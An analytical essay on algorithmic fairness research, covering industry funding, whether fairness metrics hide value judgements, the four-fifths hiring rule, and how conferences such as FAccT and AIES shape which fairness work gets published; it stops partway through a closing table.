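The argument that industry money steers fairness researchers towards formal methods relies partly on comparisons with other industries. Internal documents uncovered in lawsuits against tobacco companies showed that the people in charge of research grants, often lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive. Abdalla and Abdalla say they have no such evidence about technology companies and cannot prove any intention to influence academics. They call the tobacco analogy imperfect and say they chose it partly because distaste for tobacco money makes readers think harder about conflicts of interest. That may make the analogy useful for teaching, but it adds no evidence about fairness research.

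Drug research is a better comparison because many studies have contrasted company-funded trials with others. Young and colleagues cite reviews which found that company-funded trials more often favour the sponsor's product. These trials can be methodologically sound, since the bias may come from which results get published and how researchers interpret them. So it is reasonable to worry about the Pymetrics paper, in which a company had a clear interest in a favourable result.

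Funding is less informative about the choice between a metric and an interview. A company might prefer metrics because it can usually improve one by adjusting a model and keep selling the product. Abdalla and Abdalla come close to this argument when they write that fairness at the Vector Institute, a Toronto research centre that gets about a third of its money from industry, is "relegated simply to a mathematical problem". They do not count the institute's papers or compare them with those of a centre without industry funding.

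Reviewers' habits, public datasets and computer scientists' training could each explain the same preference for metrics. Psychometricians in the 1970s arrived at similar formulas without funding from technology companies.

Company employees have also written some of the strongest criticism of narrow technical work. Alexandra Olteanu and Su Lin Blodgett were at Microsoft Research when they published their argument that the field's idea of rigour is too limited. FAccT accepted a paper by Young and colleagues attacking the conference's sponsors.

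A direct test would compare researchers who narrowly won a company grant with those who narrowly missed one, to see whether the winners later published more formal work. Young and colleagues have proposed a registry of research funding across computer science, which would make it easier to trace who received money. Researchers would still need the companies' records to identify rejected proposals.

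## How a number can make a value judgement look like a finding

Whoever pays for it, a fairness metric can only mislead people who take it for more than someone's opinion. The concealment claim, that fairness metrics make moral choices look like scientific results, therefore needs four premises:

1. People trust a number that comes from a fixed rule more than they trust someone's judgement.
2. Choosing a fairness metric requires a value judgement.
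3. Researchers and companies report the metric without stating that judgement.
4. Readers therefore take the judgement for a scientific result and stop asking about it.

The first two have good evidence behind them. The third is true of many papers but not of the whole field, and hardly anyone has tested the fourth.

### Numbers in place of trust

Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, argues that institutions adopt strict numerical rules when outsiders distrust their judgement. Governments, for example, write detailed rules for income tax, although nobody has shown that the rules give a just result. If a government instead asked citizens to pay their fair share, they would plead hardship, and if it let experts decide what each person owes, everyone would soon suspect the experts of abusing their power.

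From 1936, the US Army Corps of Engineers could build a flood-control project only if it found that the benefits exceeded the costs. According to Porter, its engineers developed cost-benefit analysis because they were under attack from electricity companies, railways and rival agencies, not because engineers naturally want to quantify everything. When the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation both wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California, each measured the benefits by its own method, and they got contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade. Officials then pushed for uniform methods to prevent another such dispute.

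Porter accepts that governments introduced these methods partly to contain or bypass public debate, which is what critics say about fairness metrics. But opponents also used the numbers against the Corps. The railways and electricity companies made it explain its sampling and its assumptions about interest rates. They rarely won, but they made it much harder for the engineers to rely on professional discretion.

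Porter finds the same pattern in universities, where fields with little prestige or many outside critics tend to insist most on formal rules. High-energy physicists, by contrast, depend heavily on what they know about one another's reliability, according to *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology. Porter was writing before algorithmic fairness research took its present shape, but researchers in the field have to convince judges, banks and civil rights groups who have little reason to trust them, and a formula is an obvious way to do so.

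Following a fixed rule is also only one idea of what makes science objective. Daston and Galison (2007), in *Objectivity*, compared scientific atlases, the illustrated reference books that teach scientists to recognise plants, skulls or clouds. They identify three ideals:

- **Truth-to-nature:** eighteenth-century illustrators drew a perfect specimen and corrected the flaws of real ones.
- **Mechanical objectivity:** from the mid-nineteenth century, scientists tried to record each specimen with as little human intervention as possible, flaws included. Photography helped this ideal to spread, as American Scientist notes in a review.
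- **Trained judgement:** in the twentieth century, experts interpreted images using skills that they could teach but could not reduce to a rule.

Galison's *Algorists Dream of Objectivity* applies the history of scientific objectivity to sentencing algorithms. In the 1930s and 1940s, no fixed procedure could match trained observers at classifying starlight or reading recordings of brain activity. Galison warns that people who want an algorithm because it removes a judge's discretion mistake mechanical objectivity, which replaces judgement with fixed procedures, for the whole of science.

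This is weak as an argument about prediction. Computers have since become good at both tasks, and Galison cites a 1996 review in which formulas matched or beat expert judgement in 128 of 136 studies. The warning is more convincing when applied to aims. A formula may predict rearrest better than a judge, but it can't determine how much risk justifies keeping someone in jail.

### Whose complaints count in technology companies

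Widder interviewed 75 technologists remotely between early 2021 and late 2023 to study how people who build AI treat numbers and personal experience. Most worked at companies, and most were in North America or Europe. Fifty-seven were men, 13 were women, four were non-binary and one declined to say. Widder recruited some participants through other participants and varied the questions between interviews, so the study can show how a preference for numbers works but not how common it is.

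One engineer disliked filling in model cards because the answers were "subjective" and a colleague might have given different ones. His team therefore wrote software to calculate as many of the answers as possible. He had not yet worked out whether a form about ethics needed a person to answer it. Model cards were originally proposed as a way for people with different interests to ask questions about a model, but the engineer treated disagreement as a fault in the form.

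Another participant, the only woman of colour on a virtual reality team, saw white hands in place of her own whenever she used the product. She asked for a choice of skin colours. Her colleagues told her that nobody had asked for it, and the company made the hands grey. Widder presents this as a company dismissing a complaint because it came from personal experience. But the participant had first cited papers on how diversity brings users back, and that had failed too. The company may have ignored the request because no paying customer had made it, and we can't tell from this case whether a measured disparity would have persuaded it.

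Measured disparities have been effective elsewhere. Widder gives the example of Gender Shades, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru documented disparities by gender and skin type in facial analysis systems. Witnesses have since cited it before Congress. Widder wants researchers to keep using numbers, but proposes "humble technical practices" that make clear what a measurement can't show.

### The judgement inside every metric

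Hardly anyone in this debate denies that choosing a fairness metric requires a value judgement, since the impossibility theorems mean that researchers must choose between metrics, and they can't settle that choice with mathematics. The critics disagree about what this implies.

In *The Myth in the Methodology*, Green and Hu (2018) see no harm in calling a statistical measure "equal opportunity", but they think it is a mistake to assume that a system is fair because it satisfies the measure. In the COMPAS dispute, for example, both sides compared black defendants with white ones. Any defendant could also object that the tool was often wrong about people of every race, which comparisons between groups cannot measure.

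Green and Hu also object to the phrase "impossibility of fairness". The theorems rule out only a perfect balance of three particular statistics. Someone who hears that fairness is impossible may conclude that every option is as good as any other, which would justify Northpointe's position as much as ProPublica's. They conclude only that the right answers, which do exist, are not easy.

Narayanan (2025) goes further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, arguing that only a whole decision-making system can be fair or unfair, including its staff, its appeals procedure and the people it makes decisions about. An algorithm is only one part of that system, so calling it fair or unfair would be a category error, the mistake of saying that something has a property that things of its kind can't have. Narayanan co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning and has since left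 the field, calling the book "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment".

Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, some legal scholars would still object to jailing people for crimes they have not yet committed, because it fails to respect them as responsible agents. The rest of the system can also matter. After Kentucky introduced risk scores, white defendants benefited more than black defendants. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed bail more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, not because the score was more biased. Within any one county, release rose by similar amounts for both groups. A statistical study of the courts found this pattern, which an audit of the score would have missed.

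Corbett-Davies and colleagues, whose study of bail decisions Cooper and Abrams criticised, attack the standard metrics from the technical side. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2023), they point out that an even-handed rule can produce unequal error rates. Here is an invented example, in which a court detains everyone with a 60% risk of reoffending and releases everyone with a 20% risk:

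| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a 20% risk, all released | 50 | 80 |
| Defendants with a 60% risk, all detained | 50 | 20 |
| Defendants who would not reoffend | 60 | 72 |
| Of these, number detained | 20 | 8 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |

The court treats equally risky people alike, but the false positive rate is three times as high in group 1 as in group 2. To equalise the rates, it would have to release some high-risk people in group 1 or detain some low-risk people in group 2.

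Calibration does not guarantee fairness either. A lender that wanted to turn away good borrowers in minority neighbourhoods could ignore applicants' incomes and predict default from postcodes alone, and its scores could still be calibrated. Corbett-Davies and colleagues would rather have designers estimate risk accurately and weigh the consequences of each possible policy. This also involves value judgements, such as whether the recorded outcome is the right one to predict.

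| | What they object to | What numbers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Green and Hu | Treating any metric as a definition of fairness | Inform public debate about what is fair |
| Widder | Giving numbers authority over lived experience | Document disparities while admitting their limits |
| Narayanan | Judging the algorithm apart from the system around it | Warn of problems and compare whole policies |
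| Corbett-Davies and colleagues | Using statistics that penalise even-handed rules | Estimate risk and the consequences of each policy |

A better formula could satisfy Corbett-Davies and colleagues, but Green and Hu would make the same objection to any formula that claimed to settle what fairness is.

### Whether researchers state the judgement

Green and Hu accuse the field of using procedural language "to project a sense of certainty, objectivity, and stability" about disputed questions. Their main example is Dwork and colleagues' principle of treating similar people similarly, which leaves open what makes two people similar. Green and Hu call the moral positions behind such procedures "undisclosed".

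That criticism is unfair to Dwork and colleagues, who wrote that the measure of similarity should be public and open to revision. But they also wrote that it "expresses ground truth", and that society's agreement may serve as an approximation when the truth is unavailable. Green and Hu are right on the narrower point that this wording implies there is a correct answer to discover about how alike two loan applicants are.

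The sociologist Benbouzid (2022) thinks the field is becoming more open about its judgements, and traces this change through a series of disputes in *L'équité dans la machine*. Anyone with the data can calculate a group metric such as equal opportunity automatically, but measuring similarity between individuals requires someone to decide what counts as similar. Matt Kusner and colleagues then proposed counterfactual fairness, which counts a decision as fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. To test this, a researcher has to draw a diagram with arrows showing how race, for instance, affects schooling, income and address. The diagram is a theory of discrimination, and others can dispute each arrow.

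Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann dispute the whole approach because it assumes that a person could be exactly the same apart from their race. They argue that race gets its meaning from the social relations around it, and they propose diagrams of those relations instead.

At each step, researchers leave fewer decisions to the machine and have to justify more of their own. Benbouzid concludes that they are moving from mechanical objectivity towards trained judgement, and that their ideal is "reasonable partiality" rather than neutrality. A designer who accepts this ideal admits to having a point of view and gives reasons for it.

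This describes the arguments at FAccT better than it describes the average fairness paper. Benbouzid selects influential proposals and doesn't count how many researchers use them. Few of the papers that Simson and colleagues reviewed justified how they handled protected attributes. Openness also doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the field gains influence. In *From Reality to World*, John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué (2022) argue that fairness correction is shifting towards a "domination regime" that absorbs criticism.

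### How algorithms can expose discrimination

A manager who rejects a woman for a job may lie about the reason or not know it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm makes the choice. An investigator can change one detail of an application and run the program again to see whether the result changes, which is impossible with a manager.

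Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the screener, the rule that scores applicants, from the trainer, the program that learns this rule from past data. People often overlook the trainer, but it records what the company wanted. If a company set it to find people who would bring in the most sales revenue, an investigator can ask whether that was a reasonable aim. The investigator can also check whether a gap between groups comes from the aim, the data, the screener, or disadvantages that arose before anyone applied, such as worse schools.

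All of this depends on access, and researchers often need a company's consent to get it, as Wilson and colleagues did to audit Pymetrics. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to make companies store their training data and other records and let investigators experiment with them. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. They also call it naïve, "even dangerous", to equate "algorithmic" with "objective". So they agree with the critics on a good deal, and differ mainly over how much good algorithms could do under proper rules.

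*Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) describes four ways in which computing research can help without claiming to solve social problems on its own. It can measure a problem (a diagnostic), make people define it explicitly (a formaliser), show what technology can't do (a rebuttal), or draw public attention to an old injustice through a new example (a synecdoche, a part standing for the whole). The impossibility theorems rebut any promise of a score that is fair in every sense. ProPublica's work on COMPAS drew attention beyond that one product to racial inequality in American courts.

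The formaliser role bears most directly on concealment, because once an agency has to write down its goal, other people can object to it. Narayanan sees a difficulty, drawing on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials discover how they rank their values only by choosing between particular policies. An official who has to say in advance how many needless detentions are worth one prevented crime may give a figure and then find its results unacceptable. The written goal would then not be anyone's considered judgement. Narayanan therefore suggests that officials revise their goals while they build and test a model.

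Numbers can also help people work out what they value. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a simulation of bail decisions in New York, which found that an algorithm could have cut the number of people in jail by 42% without increasing crime. The result shows that judges could do better on both counts, but it doesn't show how much risk justifies detention. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson studied that question quantitatively by asking people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Their study challenges pretrial detention itself. Narayanan reports their conclusion that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk.

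### The four-fifths rule worked both ways

The US four-fifths rule for hiring depends on one ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{group's selection rate}}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}$$

A ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact on the group. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 60 in A and 40 in B could do the job well, perhaps because more people in A have had relevant training. An employer could screen them in three ways:

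| | Passed in A | Passed in B | Impact ratio | Share of those passed who could do the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased interviews | 60 | 25 | 0.42 | 100% |
| Accurate skills test | 60 | 40 | 0.67 | 100% |
| Computer game unrelated to the job | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 50% |

The interviewers turn away 15 capable people in B. None of the 15 could prove much alone, because an interviewer can find a reason to reject almost anybody. The ratio of 0.42 reveals a pattern across the rejections, and the employer then has to show that the interviews are job-related and necessary.

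The skills test also fails, but the employer could defend it with evidence that it predicts good work. The ratio can't distinguish the biased interviews from the accurate test, and only starts an inquiry that might.

The game gets a perfect ratio although it selects no better than drawing lots, and it turns away 50 capable people. The 1978 federal guidelines did not require validity studies, which check whether a test predicts performance, if the test had no adverse impact. The inquiry could therefore end before anyone asked what the game measured. An employer who advertised the ratio as proof of fairness would be reporting a correct number, but also making an unstated judgement that applicants are owed equal pass rates.

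Even counting passes rather than rejections is a choice. If 96% of one group and 80% of another pass, the ratio of the pass rates is 0.83, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But 4% of the first group and 20% of the second are rejected, so members of the second group are five times as likely to be rejected.

Narayanan believes that something like the game example is common in the hiring industry. Vendors reassure clients with bias audits but, as far as Narayanan knows, have never allowed independent audits of their products' validity. The Pymetrics auditors, for example, did not assess validity. In 2021, journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting tested Retorio, which scores applicants from videos. When they digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the applicant's face, the same video got a much higher score. If applicants in every group owned bookshelves and glasses at similar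 rates, a tool with this fault could still pass the four-fifths rule.

Narayanan adds that employers mostly use such tools to screen people for retail, call-centre and similar jobs, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build them. Fairness metrics can't detect this inequality, because they compare people within one system.

However, the rule is not the main reason employers leave their tests unvalidated. Narayanan acknowledges that traditional interviews don't predict performance very well either, and employers relied on them long before anyone sold bias audits. Without the rule, the employer in the example would have no need to defend the biased interviews. The mistake is to treat a pass as evidence of something the ratio doesn't measure.

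### Evidence that people are misled

Companies and officials describe such numbers as objective. Pruss (2021) quotes Northpointe's claim that "objective statistical assessments are, in fact, superior to human judgment". Galison reports that Anne Milgram, a former attorney general of New Jersey whose team built a risk tool for courts, called for an "objective measure of risk" in a 2014 talk. She still wanted judges to apply their own judgement to it. These statements show how people promoted the tools, but they don't show whether judges believed the claims.

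Narayanan cites research showing that many judges often override scores for moral reasons the designers left out, such as the lower culpability of young defendants.

The best evidence about regulators is historical. *Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022) surveys 58 critical works and was funded by the same National Science Foundation and Amazon programme that some critics distrust. Drawing on Ochigame, Weinberg describes how American civil rights and feminist activists challenged insurers for pricing policies by risk group. The insurers answered that fairness was a complex technical matter, and the debate shifted from whether they should classify people by risk to whether their predictions were accurate. In the 1970s, credit-scoring companies also appealed to statistical objectivity to fend off a ban on their scores.

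In both cases, companies used the authority of numbers for political ends. But the lobbying might have worked without the numbers, and some legislators may have understood the value judgement and agreed with it.

Reformers can benefit from the same effect. ProPublica's figures also depend on the judgement that unequal rates of false alarms are unfair, which academics argued about for years. Narayanan writes that this debate mattered little to the public, for whom the disparities "seemed to speak for themselves".

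Nobody seems to have published the most direct test of the concealment claim. A researcher could show the same screening tool to three groups of hiring managers, the first with no fairness figure, the second with an impact ratio of 0.95, and the third with that ratio and a note that nobody has checked whether the tool predicts performance. If the managers who saw only the ratio were the least likely to ask for evidence of validity, the ratio would have stopped them from asking. If all three groups asked equally often, that would count against the claim.

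### When a metric reveals a judgement and when it hides one

A metric tends to reveal a judgement when someone who disagrees with that judgement has the access and resources to examine the choices behind the metric. The railways could pay experts to scrutinise the Army Corps's figures. A person rejected for a call-centre job on the basis of a computer game usually can't see the data and may not know which metric the vendor used. When the vendor also chooses, calculates and reports the metric, nobody else is in a position to notice what it leaves out.

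Lawyers at the Oxford Internet Institute have proposed a way to keep the value judgement visible. As Benbouzid describes it, they want metrics to be an early warning system that gives courts statistical evidence, with judges still making the decision. Their preferred measure compares the groups' results after accounting for one or more factors, such as qualifications. The parties can then argue in open court about which factors are legitimate.

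As Goodhart's law predicts, a metric stops working as a warning once someone turns it into a target. In their textbook, Narayanan and his coauthors accept metrics as diagnostics but say that nobody should treat them as constraints. For example, to raise its ratio from 0.42 to 0.80, the employer with the biased interviews needs to pass 23 more people from group B. If it picks them at random from the 75 it rejected, only about five will be able to do the job, and it will still turn away about ten capable people. The interviewers will be as biased as before, but the ratio will no longer give anyone a reason to investigate them.

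## Whether other venues and other rules produce different fairness research

If the rules at ICML and NeurIPS push researchers towards metrics, conferences with other rules should publish a different mix of work. Four smaller venues allow a rough test. They differ in how long papers can be, who reviews them, and whether a sociologist can present a study there and still publish it in a journal.

### FAccT, AIES, EAAMO and FORC

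FAccT's statement of purpose goes beyond technical remedies for bias to include the question of whether people should hand a decision over to a computer at all. The Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) also began in 2018, as a small gathering beside a much larger AI conference. The first meeting included 57 papers (AIES, 2025). The conference's programme chairs come from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and philosophy.

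The Conference on Equity and Access in Algorithms, Mechanisms, and Optimization (EAAMO), which started in 2021, brings together computer scientists, economists and social scientists. Its aim, according to its *Call for Participation* for 2026, is "expanding access to opportunity for underserved communities". The Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC) is the most formal of the four. It aims to build a community that applies theoretical computer science, statistics and economics to social problems, according to the preface to its *7th Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing* (2026).

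| | FAccT 2026 | AIES 2026 | EAAMO 2026 | FORC 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 pages | 10 pages | No limit at submission, 14 pages in the proceedings | Published papers mostly ran from 11 to 27 pages |
| Can authors keep the full paper out of the proceedings? | Yes, they publish an abstract | Yes, they publish an abstract and a link | Yes | One paper takes up a single page |
| Time from deadline to final decision | 92 days | 56 days | 85 days | Two rounds of submissions |

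The length limits for FAccT and AIES exclude references. FAccT, AIES and EAAMO have not changed their length rules since 2025, according to that year's calls from FAccT and EAAMO and to AIES's *Call for Papers*.

FAccT's limit of 14 pages and ICML's limit of eight are not directly comparable. FAccT submissions use a single column, whereas ICML and AIES use two, which fit more words on a page (FAccT, 2025). AIES's ten pages may well hold more text than FAccT's 14.

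FAccT took 92 days to decide on submissions in 2026, the same as ICML, and AIES took less time than both. Comparing these venues with ICML therefore can't show what researchers would do with a more relaxed schedule.

The bigger differences are in scope and reviewing. FAccT asks authors to choose from six focus areas, such as "law and policy" or "power and practice", and uses their choices to find reviewers with the right expertise. According to the FAccT (2026) author guide, reviewers will apply the scholarly criteria of the paper's area. EAAMO has six tracks, including separate ones for theory, empirical studies and position papers.

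Three of the venues also let authors withhold the full paper from the proceedings, which helps legal scholars and social scientists because some journals won't consider work that has already appeared in proceedings. At FAccT, 11 of the 217 papers accepted in 2025 (5%) appeared only as abstracts, compared with 17% from 2018 to 2021. The fall could mean that fewer people from journal-based fields take part, or that more of them now think a FAccT paper is worth having.

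### The two papers at these venues

The student with the constraint could submit to FORC if the theorem is strong enough. FAccT might not consider the paper, because its call excludes work without "deep engagement with the social components of computational systems". To qualify, the student would have to discuss who might use the model and what happens to the people it misjudges. FAccT's rules therefore also filter research, but in the opposite direction from ICML's.

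The welfare-office study fits FAccT's "experiences and interactions" area, which covers decision support and organisational practices. It also suits AIES, whose 2026 call encourages work on AI in real institutions and lists "non-adoption in practice" as a topic (AIES, 2026). A finding that caseworkers ignore the score when they have time would therefore be of interest there in itself. The study would not suit FORC.

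Since 2026, FAccT has also let reviewers ask for a revision. That year, authors had three and a half weeks and an extra page for revisions, and explained their changes in a cover letter. The welfare-office researcher could reread the transcripts, add quotations and narrow the conclusions in that time, but couldn't study a second office. For 2027, FAccT has extended the revision period to about five weeks.

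### What FAccT published from 2018 to 2021

The selection claim predicts that metrics will lose some of their dominance once a venue welcomes both papers. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) provides the fullest evidence about the early years. It classifies all 224 papers from the first four conferences, 186 of them full length, by topic and method. The team included Cooper and Kleinberg, whose work on trade-offs and impossibility theorems appeared in earlier sections.

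A paper could have several topics, so these shares add up to more than 100%:

| Topic | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Fairness | 69% |
| Transparency | 26% |
| Accountability | 26% |
| Long-term impact | 17% |
| Other topics, such as privacy | 31% |

Most of the fairness papers studied unequal outcomes between social groups, the kind of inequality that group metrics measure. Few studied fair procedures, such as whether people can contest a decision. Research on accountability mostly proposed technical audits or industry standards and rarely addressed regulation.

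The methods were more varied. Laufer and colleagues classed 61% of the papers as science and engineering and 30% as humanities, social science or arts. About 33% used qualitative empirical methods, such as interviews, and 19% used quantitative empirical methods, such as randomised experiments. Fieldwork therefore had a substantial place at FAccT within its first four years. The figures don't establish that qualitative work was more common than mathematical work, because a paper that proves a theorem or proposes a constraint may belong to neither group.

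The team also ran a program to find groups of words that tend to occur in the same papers. It produced 22 topics, four of them about fairness, including one marked by words such as "optimal" and "cost". Topics related to fairness and machine learning dominated overall, but law, social science and ethics grew over the four years and by 2021 formed one of the most common themes.

A citation map suggests that the two kinds of research remained partly separate. One large cluster of papers that cite one another deals with fairness in machine learning, and its most-cited paper is Hardt and colleagues' proposal of equal opportunity. Another deals with social science, ethics and accountability, and its most-cited paper is by Selbst and colleagues. The citation data were incomplete, so the team checked its clusters against a second database.

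The choice of datasets is stronger evidence that researchers brought their habits with them to FAccT, whose broad mission evidently did little to change which datasets they used. Among the 75 FAccT papers that used a ready-made dataset, 19% used Adult, 17% COMPAS and 11% German Credit. These are also the three most popular datasets in fairness research generally, in the same order. Only 23 of the 224 papers collected original empirical data.

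### Formal fairness papers with more varied reviewers

A critic could answer that FAccT's formal papers may at least be better than ICML's, because their authors expect a lawyer or sociologist to read them. In *(Unfair) Norms in Fairness Research*, Chien, Bergman and colleagues (2024) examined formal papers at FAccT and AIES. They began with all 681 papers from 2018 to 2022, removed those that appeared only as abstracts or outside the proceedings, and kept every remaining paper with at least one formal definition of fairness and one model-based decision process.

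That left 139 papers, 87 from FAccT and 52 from AIES. Formal fairness papers made up about a fifth of the original 681 and a larger share of the full papers in the proceedings. Their share was similar at the two conferences, 21% and 20%.

Most of these papers tested ideas on existing datasets. The next largest group developed theory. Relatively few researchers collected new data, although that number rose in 2022. Researchers usually reduced protected attributes to two groups, such as female and male or black and white. Some datasets recorded other gender categories, but researchers generally left them out of the analysis.

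Chien and colleagues also recorded what the papers explained:

- 89.7% gave no definition of the labels for protected attributes.
- 20.6% of the studies that considered age didn't give the age ranges they used.
- 15.9% acknowledged at least one limitation of a dataset.
- 1.4% did something to reduce such a limitation, such as adding data or asking an expert to relabel it.

Authors probably left out age ranges and the fact that a dataset was unrepresentative because they followed the papers they had read and reviewers didn't insist on these details. Page limits can't explain the omissions, since each detail takes only a sentence. A lack of reviewers from other disciplines can't explain them either, unless the papers mostly went to computer scientists.

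Chien and colleagues tested their classification scheme by independently coding only two papers and comparing the results, which is a weak check on judgements such as whether a paper acknowledges a limitation. They also didn't study ICML or NeurIPS papers for comparison. Simson and colleagues found similar habits in a sample of 142 publications from a wider range of venues, but some papers may be in both samples.

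### Narrowness without metrics

Some of the field's gaps are geographic and have little to do with metrics. Chien and colleagues found that 78% of the author affiliations they counted were in the United States, as were 73% of the datasets whose country they could identify. They also summarise related reviews, in which Septiandri and colleagues (2023) found that the people and data studied at FAccT come disproportionately from Western, rich and democratic countries, and Van Berkel and colleagues (2023) found a bias towards the United States at both FAccT and CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. CHI publishes many interview studies, so more qualitative work alone evidently doesn't make a field more international.

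Abdu and colleagues (2023) found that FAccT papers use racial categories inconsistently, often follow the legal categories of a particular country, and rarely explain their choice. American legal categories may be reasonable in a study of American employers, but a researcher who applies them to another country without saying why is still judging which differences matter there.

In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), Birhane and colleagues criticised ethics papers at FAccT and AIES for relying on speculative theories from Western philosophy. Chien and colleagues summarise the result as a lack of concrete cases and too little acknowledgement of the communities that AI harms. A venue could therefore replace half its papers on fairness constraints with moral philosophy and still publish no social research, such as studies of how a welfare office uses algorithms.

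### What people at FAccT think of it

Laufer and colleagues also surveyed people who had written, reviewed or organised for FAccT. They emailed 918 people, and 60 (6.5%) replied. With so few replies, the answers can't represent the community, since people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. The list left out authors whose papers FAccT had rejected, who might have the most to say about selection. No respondents called themselves conservative or libertarian.

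On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents gave FAccT an average of 3.95 for exposing its members to ideas from other disciplines, but only 3.11 for the effect of mixed backgrounds on the quality of peer review. The scores didn't seem to depend on the respondent's own field.

Several respondents wanted separate tracks, with papers going only to reviewers from the relevant discipline. One respondent objected that FAccT should rise above disciplinary standards rather than reproduce them. A panel of sociologists could judge the welfare-office researcher's fieldwork but might miss a mistake about how the risk score works. A mixed panel could catch both kinds of error, but one reviewer might reject the study for lacking a benchmark and another for lacking social theory.

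Respondents rated research on algorithms fairly high for intellectual merit but much lower for broader impact and for priority in future work, where it fell behind three of the other four topics. We would expect these ratings if researchers earn credit for algorithms that they don't consider the most useful work. But the ratings are weak evidence for the selection claim, because respondents were judging kinds of research, not explaining why they had chosen their own projects.

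Some respondents worried about industry researchers in key conference positions and wanted stricter disclosure of funding. One thought that certain questions were difficult to ask inside a company. Others hoped that industry researchers would keep contributing. One technical respondent had heard people speak "with true disdain towards engineers", and another thought that FAccT had come to consist of criticism. So in the view of some people who do formal work, an interdisciplinary venue can also discourage it.

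Laufer and colleagues say they began the study already convinced that FAccT needed more diverse topics, politics and methods. That may have influenced their questions, but it doesn't affect the count of datasets.

### FAccT's newer papers

Nobody seems to have repeated Laufer and colleagues' classification for the years since 2021. The closest substitute comes from FAccT (2026), which reports the main focus area of all 325 papers it accepted that year:

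| Focus area | Accepted papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and evaluation practices | 115 | 35% |
| Experiences and interactions | 78 | 24% |
| Power and practice | 40 | 12% |
| System development and deployment | 32 | 10% |
| Law and policy | 30 | 9% |
| Normative foundations and implications | 30 | 9% |

The constraint paper would probably fall under system development and deployment, which includes the theoretical analysis of algorithms. If so, papers that try to build something fairer are now a small minority at FAccT. But evaluations would include both a new fairness metric and an interview study of how companies carry out audits, so the share of quantitative fairness papers could be close to 10% or well above it.

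The large number of evaluations reflects what people submit. In 2025, more than half of submissions carried the "evaluations" label, but authors could choose several labels that year, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Measuring and testing systems is still the most common kind of work at the venue, even though it also invites history, law and philosophy.

FAccT's experience with revisions gives some idea of how a change in rules can affect acceptance rates. In 2026, it accepted 109 papers in the first round and requested revisions to 304 others, of which it later accepted 216 (71%). The overall acceptance rate rose from 26.8% in 2025 to 33%. At the 2025 rate, FAccT would have accepted about 264 of the 985 submissions, 61 fewer than it did.

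The programme chairs credit the increase to both the revisions and the quality of submissions, but the totals can't show how much each contributed or which authors benefited. Acceptance rates for each focus area before and after the change might show whether revision helped fieldwork papers more than constraint papers, but FAccT has published only the number of accepted papers in each area.

### Impact statements, tracks and CRAFT sessions

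Organisers can also keep a conference's format and add requirements for authors. In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to include a broader impact statement, and the next year it moved such questions into a checklist. These requirements make authors consider possible harm, but mostly after they have chosen a project and finished the experiments. The student could add a paragraph about misuse without changing the constraint, the datasets or the idea of fairness behind them.

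AIES and FAccT give authors an extra page for statements about their research. At AIES, these optional statements can cover ethics, possible harm or positionality, meaning how the authors' background may have influenced the research. AIES tells authors to discuss the limitations of their methods in the main text instead. EAAMO goes further by having reviewers consider how soundly a paper deals with ethical problems, alongside its technical quality. Because this review can affect whether a paper is accepted, it is more likely to change the research than a statement that authors can add at the end.

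Cooper and Abrams's proposal that researchers write down their moral assumptions would change a paper's argument as well as its last page. AIES's 2026 call comes closest to adopting it, encouraging authors to make their "methodological commitments explicit" and to connect ethical claims to particular institutions or policies. Neither appeared in the 2025 call. An explicit requirement would affect the constraint paper more, because the student would have to defend the assumption that equal error rates are fair, and a reviewer could reject the defence.

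Another approach is to create a separate track with its own criteria. NeurIPS introduced one for datasets and benchmarks in 2021, according to its *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025), and added another for position papers in 2025. Each track has its own chairs, reviewers and selection process, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

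NeurIPS (2025) received nearly 700 submissions to its position-paper track in the track's first year and considered 496 after withdrawals and initial checks. Machine learning researchers are evidently willing to write arguments when a leading conference will consider them. The count includes every subject in machine learning, so it doesn't show how many submissions were about fairness. A fairness researcher could use the track to argue that a popular metric is misguided without having to propose a better one.

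FAccT's CRAFT programme is open to people who don't write academic papers. It consists of workshops, discussions, site visits and similar sessions. FAccT (2025) asked for perspectives that the conference often lacks, including those of disabled and indigenous people. For 2026, FAccT accepted proposals of up to four pages in any readable layout and required no university affiliation or conference experience. It especially encouraged proposals that involve local communities.

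A group of benefit claimants could therefore run a session on the welfare office's risk score and question the researchers who study such systems. That might change what somebody in the audience works on next. But a session isn't a peer-reviewed paper, so it will do less for a doctoral student who needs publications to get a job.

### Who submits where

The differences between venues could arise even if no reviewer had any preference. Suppose researchers write 100 constraint papers and 100 fieldwork papers, and two conferences each accept 30% of whatever they receive:

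| | Large machine learning conference | Interdisciplinary conference |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint papers submitted | 90 | 10 |
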